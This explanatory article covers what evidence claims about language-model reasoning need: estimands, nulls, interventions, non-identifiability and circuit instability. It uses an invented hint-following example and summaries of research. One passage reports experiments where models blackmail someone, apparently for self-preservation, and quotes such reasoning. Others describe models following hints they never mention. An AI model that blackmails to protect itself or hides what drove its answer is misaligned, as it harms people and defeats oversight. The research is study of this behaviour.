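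As a further check, they altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers before the turning point, and in 95 percent when they altered a fifth of those after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when they altered the earlier numbers they also deleted everything after the turning point, which left the model no chance to correct itself. Altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28 percent of runs. The original later sentences may have had no effect because they agreed with an answer the model had already reached, while false numbers in the same place could still mislead it.

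The earlier sentences looked more like real deliberation. Before settling on an answer, gpt-oss-20b often favoured one or more others and then dropped them, and the same ones tended to recur when it attempted the problem again. This is good evidence that the early text affects the answer, but a sentence can affect the answer without describing the computation that produced the sentence. If a model writes "36 + 59 = 95", the 95 may determine everything that follows, but the sentence doesn't mention the path for the approximate size or the one for the last digit.

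## What further evidence a claim about model reasoning needs

Suppose a language model gets this question: "A theatre has 4 rows of 12 seats, and 9 seats are broken. How many can people use?" The options are A (29), B (49), C (39) and D (57). The prompt also contains a hint, "A professor thinks the answer is C". The model writes "4 × 12 = 48" and "48 − 9 = 39", then chooses C. An attribution method gives the hint a high score, and someone concludes that the model chose C because of the hint rather than by solving the problem.

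That conclusion requires both that the hint affected the answer and that the arithmetic didn't. C is the correct answer, so the hint and the arithmetic both lead to it, and the model's choice of C doesn't show whether the arithmetic affected it. The written working is little evidence either, because it would look the same if the model had started from 39 and worked backwards.

A high score is a reason to look further. Six kinds of evidence would turn it into support for the conclusion:

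| Evidence | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| An estimand stated before choosing the method | The score answers a different question from the one in the claim |
| Stability across samples, seeds and settings | The result is an accident of one run or one setting |
| Comparison with a suitable null | The result would appear even without the claimed reasoning |
| Interventions with results predicted in advance | The hint and the answer merely go together, or someone fitted the story to the results |
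| Tests on which rival explanations disagree | A rival fits all the results so far |
| Success on new inputs | The explanation holds only for the prompts that suggested it |

### Stating the estimand first

Imagine three models. The follower can't solve the problem and copies the hint. The solver ignores the hint whenever it has the problem. The deferrer can solve the problem but goes along with a hint if there is one. These invented numbers are the percentages of runs in which each model chooses C when the prompt always lists the options but may leave out the hint or the problem:

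| Parts of the prompt present | Follower | Deferrer | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Hint only | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Problem only | 31 | 95 | 95 |
| Both | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| **Fall in C when the hint goes** | 66 | 2 | 2 |
| **Shapley score of the hint** | 68 | 36 | 36 |

The last two rows report different estimands. For the solver, the Shapley value gives the hint half of the 72 points it divides, although removing the hint from the full prompt makes almost no difference. The hint's share is this large because the Shapley value also counts prompts without the problem, where the model has only the hint to work from. The score is correct for its estimand, but it isn't evidence that the solver used the hint on the full prompt. The solver and the deferrer also have identical tables, so no method that uses only these numbers can distinguish them.

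*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question to match claims with evidence. At the level of association, we can ask whether models' answers tend to agree with hints. At the level of intervention, we can ask whether adding a hint changes how often models choose the hinted option. At the counterfactual level, we can ask whether this model, on this run, would have chosen something else without the hint. Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one, and the claim about answer C is at the counterfactual level, which is the highest.

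They also list the estimands behind common methods. Patching, in this table, means replacing some of a network's internal activity, often with activity from a run on another prompt:

| Method | What it estimates | A claim that goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How sensitive the output is to an input, or the input's contribution relative to a baseline | The model relied mainly on the hint |
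| Probe | Whether a classifier can read a concept from internal activity | The model uses that concept |
| Patching and circuit analysis | How replacing internal activity changes the output | These parts are the mechanism |
| Sparse autoencoder | A set of units that reproduces the activity with few units active at once | These units are the model's own concepts |

Joshi and colleagues classify feature attribution as association. This slightly underrates SHAP, which works by changing a model's inputs, because elsewhere they count changes to a prompt as interventions.

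Some researchers consider counterfactual claims extremely hard to establish because someone has to specify everything that stays fixed. This is easier in one respect for networks than for people, because the code specifies every step and an experimenter can rerun a prompt with the same random numbers. But once the responses to the original and changed prompts differ by a word, it is unclear what counts as the same run. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, avoid this problem by keeping the written response fixed and measuring how a change to the prompt alters the next-token probabilities. They use this method to study how a suggestion that the model never mentions influences its reasoning.

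### Stability and the right null

If each percentage above came from 100 runs, chance alone could move it by several points. The follower's fall of 66 points is much too large to be chance, but a fall of 2 points isn't evidence of an effect. The experimenter should also reword the hint and reorder the options. If the effect vanished when 39 became option A, the model might simply tend to choose C.

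A null shows what the same analysis would find without the claimed reasoning. The randomised-network test is too easy to pass here, because a network with random weights can't read the hint. A more demanding null is a sentence that mentions C without recommending it, such as "Option C is in blue". If that sentence raises the share of C answers as much as the hint does, the model is probably responding to the letter rather than the professor's opinion.

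*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) shows how much the choice of null can matter. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activity as it processed their names. The probes explained about 45 percent of the variation using only the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the network processes it. When the researchers kept the embeddings and randomised the later layers, probes on the last layer still explained about 38 percent. Someone who compared the trained last layer with random guessing would therefore attribute to the later layers information about location that was already in the embeddings. Only the improvement over 38 percent is evidence that the later layers learned anything about location during training.

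### Removing, replacing and contradicting the hint

Next, the experimenter writes down what each explanation predicts, then changes the prompt or the working. These numbers are also invented. Each entry gives the most common answer and the percentage of runs that produced it.

| Change | Follower | Deferrer | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C 97 | C 97 | C 97 |
| Remove the hint | C 31 | C 95 | C 95 |
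| Replace it with "A professor wrote this question" | C 30 | C 94 | C 95 |
| Change the hint to recommend A | A 96 | A 80 | C 93 |
| Keep the hint, but change the written 48 to 58 | C 95 | C 82 | B 88 |
| Recommend A and change 48 to 58 | A 94 | A 79 | B 87 |

If removing the hint cuts C to 31 percent, both parts of the claim gain support, because the model needed the hint and does little better without it than a guess among four options. If C stays at 95 percent, the model can solve the problem without the hint, but it may not have done so when the hint was there.

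The neutral sentence tests whether the follower responds to the recommendation or to any sentence about a professor. If the follower had still chosen C in 97 percent of runs with the neutral sentence, the recommendation couldn't explain the fall. Perhaps any mention of a professor makes that model treat the question as an exam and work more carefully.

The contrary hint is the first test that distinguishes a model that defers to the professor from one that solves the problem. The model is giving the professor's opinion more weight than the arithmetic if it switches to A, but not if it stays with C.

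To intervene on the intermediate result, the experimenter copies the model's working up to "4 × 12 = 48", changes 48 to 58, and lets the model continue. Subtracting 9 from 58 gives 49, which is option B, so an answer of B is evidence that the model relies on its written working. An answer of C is harder to interpret, because the model could be following the hint or could have noticed the mistake and recalculated. Adding the contrary hint separates these explanations, because the model would answer A if it followed the hint, B if it used the written number, and C if it recalculated.

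*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a similar test on real models, in which researchers put a hint into the model's reasoning instead of the prompt. The question stays the same, and the model continues the text as if it had written the hint itself.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with hints that always favored a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of responses giving the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of its reasoning into a prompt with no hint, then the first two sentences,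 and so on, and let the model finish 100 times from each point.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as more sentences from a hinted response were copied into a prompt without the hint, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had therefore influenced the reasoning at many points, and the text carried this influence after the hint was gone. The word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30 percent less often in hinted responses. These were selected cases from one model, so they don't show how often hints work like this.

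*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) also reports that the reasoning models wrote under hinted prompts had a significant causal effect on the answer, even when it didn't mention the hint. So an answer can depend on both the hint and the reasoning, because a hint can influence which facts a model recalls and whether it checks them.

### New inputs

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example of two explanations that only new inputs can separate. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a grammatical gender for the doctor. In a hypothetical training set, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine form could be detecting doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which wouldn't. More examples of the same kind can't settle the question.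 Researchers need sentences about men who aren't doctors, or doctors who aren't men.

For the theatre problem, new inputs would include other problems, harder arithmetic and hints from other sources, such as a leaked answer key. The original claim is about one answer, so it could be true even if the model handles all of these differently. But people usually care about one answer because of what it implies about the next one. If the model copies the hint because it defers to professors, it should copy less often when the hint comes from a five-year-old.

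### What interventions assume

An intervention shows that a change to the prompt or the network changed the output, but explaining why requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for patching. The parts that researchers change must include all the causal pathways, the change must not activate a pathway that is normally idle, and the output they measure must reflect the behaviour they care about. Makelov and others showed that patching a set of internal directions sometimes violates the second assumption, producing the expected behaviour through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

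The tests on the theatre problem rely on similar assumptions. Removing the hint tests the effect of hints only if no other clue to the answer remains. The contrary hint creates a disagreement that wasn't in the original prompt, and the model might then ignore its own arithmetic even if it had used that arithmetic when the hint agreed. Changing 48 to 58 relies on the model treating the edited number like one it wrote itself.

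Macar and colleagues found that the last kind of assumption can fail badly. They used scenarios in which models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. But when the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept one with the intended meaning, some kinds of sentence reduced blackmail by up to 100 percent. A handwritten edit may have no effect because it looked out of place and the model ignored it.

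Models can also repeat an idea after an experimenter removes it, so Macar and colleagues kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer came back. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" took about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. These results suggest that the sentences about self-preservation did little to bring about the decision, though a reader of the original text might reasonably have taken self-preservation as the motive.

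### When removing a used part changes nothing

In the invented results, the deferrer follows the hint when it is present, but removing the hint doesn't change its answer, because it then relies on the arithmetic and still chooses C. The simple counterfactual test therefore makes it look as though the deferrer didn't use the hint.

Méloux and colleagues build the smallest network with this kind of redundancy. It copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. Switching off A or B alone doesn't change the output, just as removing one of two risk factors doesn't change a penalty that either can trigger.

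Suppose we look instead for a circuit that reproduces the output with everything else switched off. A alone, B alone, and the two together all do this perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and any choice between them would be arbitrary because swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged.

The observations fit several explanations, a problem called lack of identifiability. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, but a different intervention does. If X is 1 and we force A to 0, the network still outputs 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts 0, so it fails, and one that includes only B fails in the same way when we force B to 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. The contrary hint likewise distinguishes the explanations of the deferrer, because it makes the two routes lead to different answers.

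### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Several explanations can remain even with better interventions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could try every possible circuit.

Eighty-five circuits in the network computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's units could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in about 536 ways that matched the units' activity, which gives more than 45,000 readings in total. Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. But the readings also differ on which logical steps the network takes.

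They also tried the reverse order, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They counted a match only if changing those values in the network altered the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even successful interventions didn't determine which algorithm the network used.

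The problem grew in repeat experiments with other logic gates and wider hidden layers. Going from two to five units per layer raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

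Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks, and they accept that large language models might behave differently. But they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should explain why. Preferring simpler explanations didn't single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit in an explanation is a good reason to reject it for a completely different one.

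### How much circuits vary

Even a single method for finding circuits can return a different circuit each time researchers use it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied a popular family of methods that score every connection in a network and keep the important ones. Some calculate the scores with integrated gradients. They applied these methods to GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The three tasks were identifying who receives an object in a sentence, matching a verb to its subject, and choosing a year later than a given one.

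They drew 100 samples from each dataset, with repeats allowed, and used each one to search for a circuit. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72 percent of their connections. Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

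Changing the method's settings could matter much more. On the year task in one Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only 3 (an overlap of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the examples, so neither was preferable on accuracy.

Some of this variation is real, because it remained when the researchers calculated the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small exactly. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, so an average circuit may poorly describe what happens on any particular prompt. The approximate methods added more variation, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

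Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. Some of the instability could come from small samples or rough approximations, and better methods could reduce it. But more runs would never distinguish the solver from the deferrer in the first invented table, because their true percentages are the same. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. Their study covers one family of methods and three simple tasks, and its measure counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by minor connections that vary between resamples.

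### Do published papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers that explain networks by their internal parts. None had a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would establish the causal claim, though six discussed some of these assumptions elsewhere in the paper. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person classified them, so we can't infer how common the omission is.

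Two people then classified 30 papers and also found no such section. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't be expected to include a section on assumptions. From the same material, they judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers treated a good test result as causal support without separately stating what would justify that. The count depends on how their disagreements are resolved, and they agreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions in only 57 percent of cases.

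Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the wording of each claim with the method behind it. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 percent used language that readers could take as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. One example is writing that a model "encodes" a concept when the only evidence is a probe. The figure falls to 47 percent if certain conventional phrases don't count against a paper.

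The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original classification. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the claims separately and agreed only moderately. People checked 43 of the claims against the papers. The audit scored cautious wording such as "may encode" as unqualified. Joshi and colleagues say the result concerns the field's language and isn't evidence that the field's findings are unreliable.

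Lin and Liu recommend that authors say whether a claim is causal, explain how the evidence supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one core assumption, and describe what would change if it failed. This wouldn't take long for the theatre problem, where the most doubtful assumption is probably that the contrary hint doesn't change how the model works. If that assumption fails, the experiment shows only what the model does when a hint contradicts its arithmetic, and the claim about the original answer loses its best support.

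### Useful explanations and true ones

Researchers disagree about whether it matters if several explanations pass all these tests. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a pragmatic approach, built around measurable tasks that stand in for safety goals, from an ambitious one that aims to understand the mechanism completely.

A pragmatist judges an explanation by how well it helps people predict and control the model, and so isn't troubled by two incompatible explanations that do this equally well. Méloux and colleagues take this view but require researchers to state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. Which explanation does best is then a matter of fact. If several tie, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method returned.

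The follower and the deferrer will both repeat a pupil's wrong answer, so a school that only wants to predict this can treat them alike. A company that wants the model to solve problems without hints has to distinguish them, because only the deferrer can. Joshi and colleagues raise this kind of case against pure pragmatism. Success on one task is good evidence of success on another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second, so pragmatists need identifiability too, at least for the differences that affect their goals.

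Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a realist view. They argue that training produces structure inside a network, and that this structure is itself an explanation of the network's behaviour, which exists before researchers extract it. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer. Both of the earlier formulas for the larger of two numbers always give the right result, but only one is a faithful explanation of network A.

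Realists can accept all the results about XOR. The network performed one definite sequence of arithmetic, and the ambiguity arose when researchers tried to summarise that arithmetic as logic gates. Failing to identify the right summary doesn't prove that there isn't one. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so non-identifiability is most damaging to realists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recognise that their programme depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

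Some competing explanations may be the same explanation in different forms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. They use this idea to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first specifying it. Such a test could leave fewer distinct explanations to choose from, but it wouldn't show which one is right.

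Two deferring models could produce every number in the invented tables in different ways. One might work out 39 and then switch to the professor's answer whenever the two differ, while the other might start from the professor's answer and write working to fit it. A pragmatist can ignore this difference until a prediction depends on it, but a realist would want to know which model had solved the problem, and would have to look inside the networks to find out.
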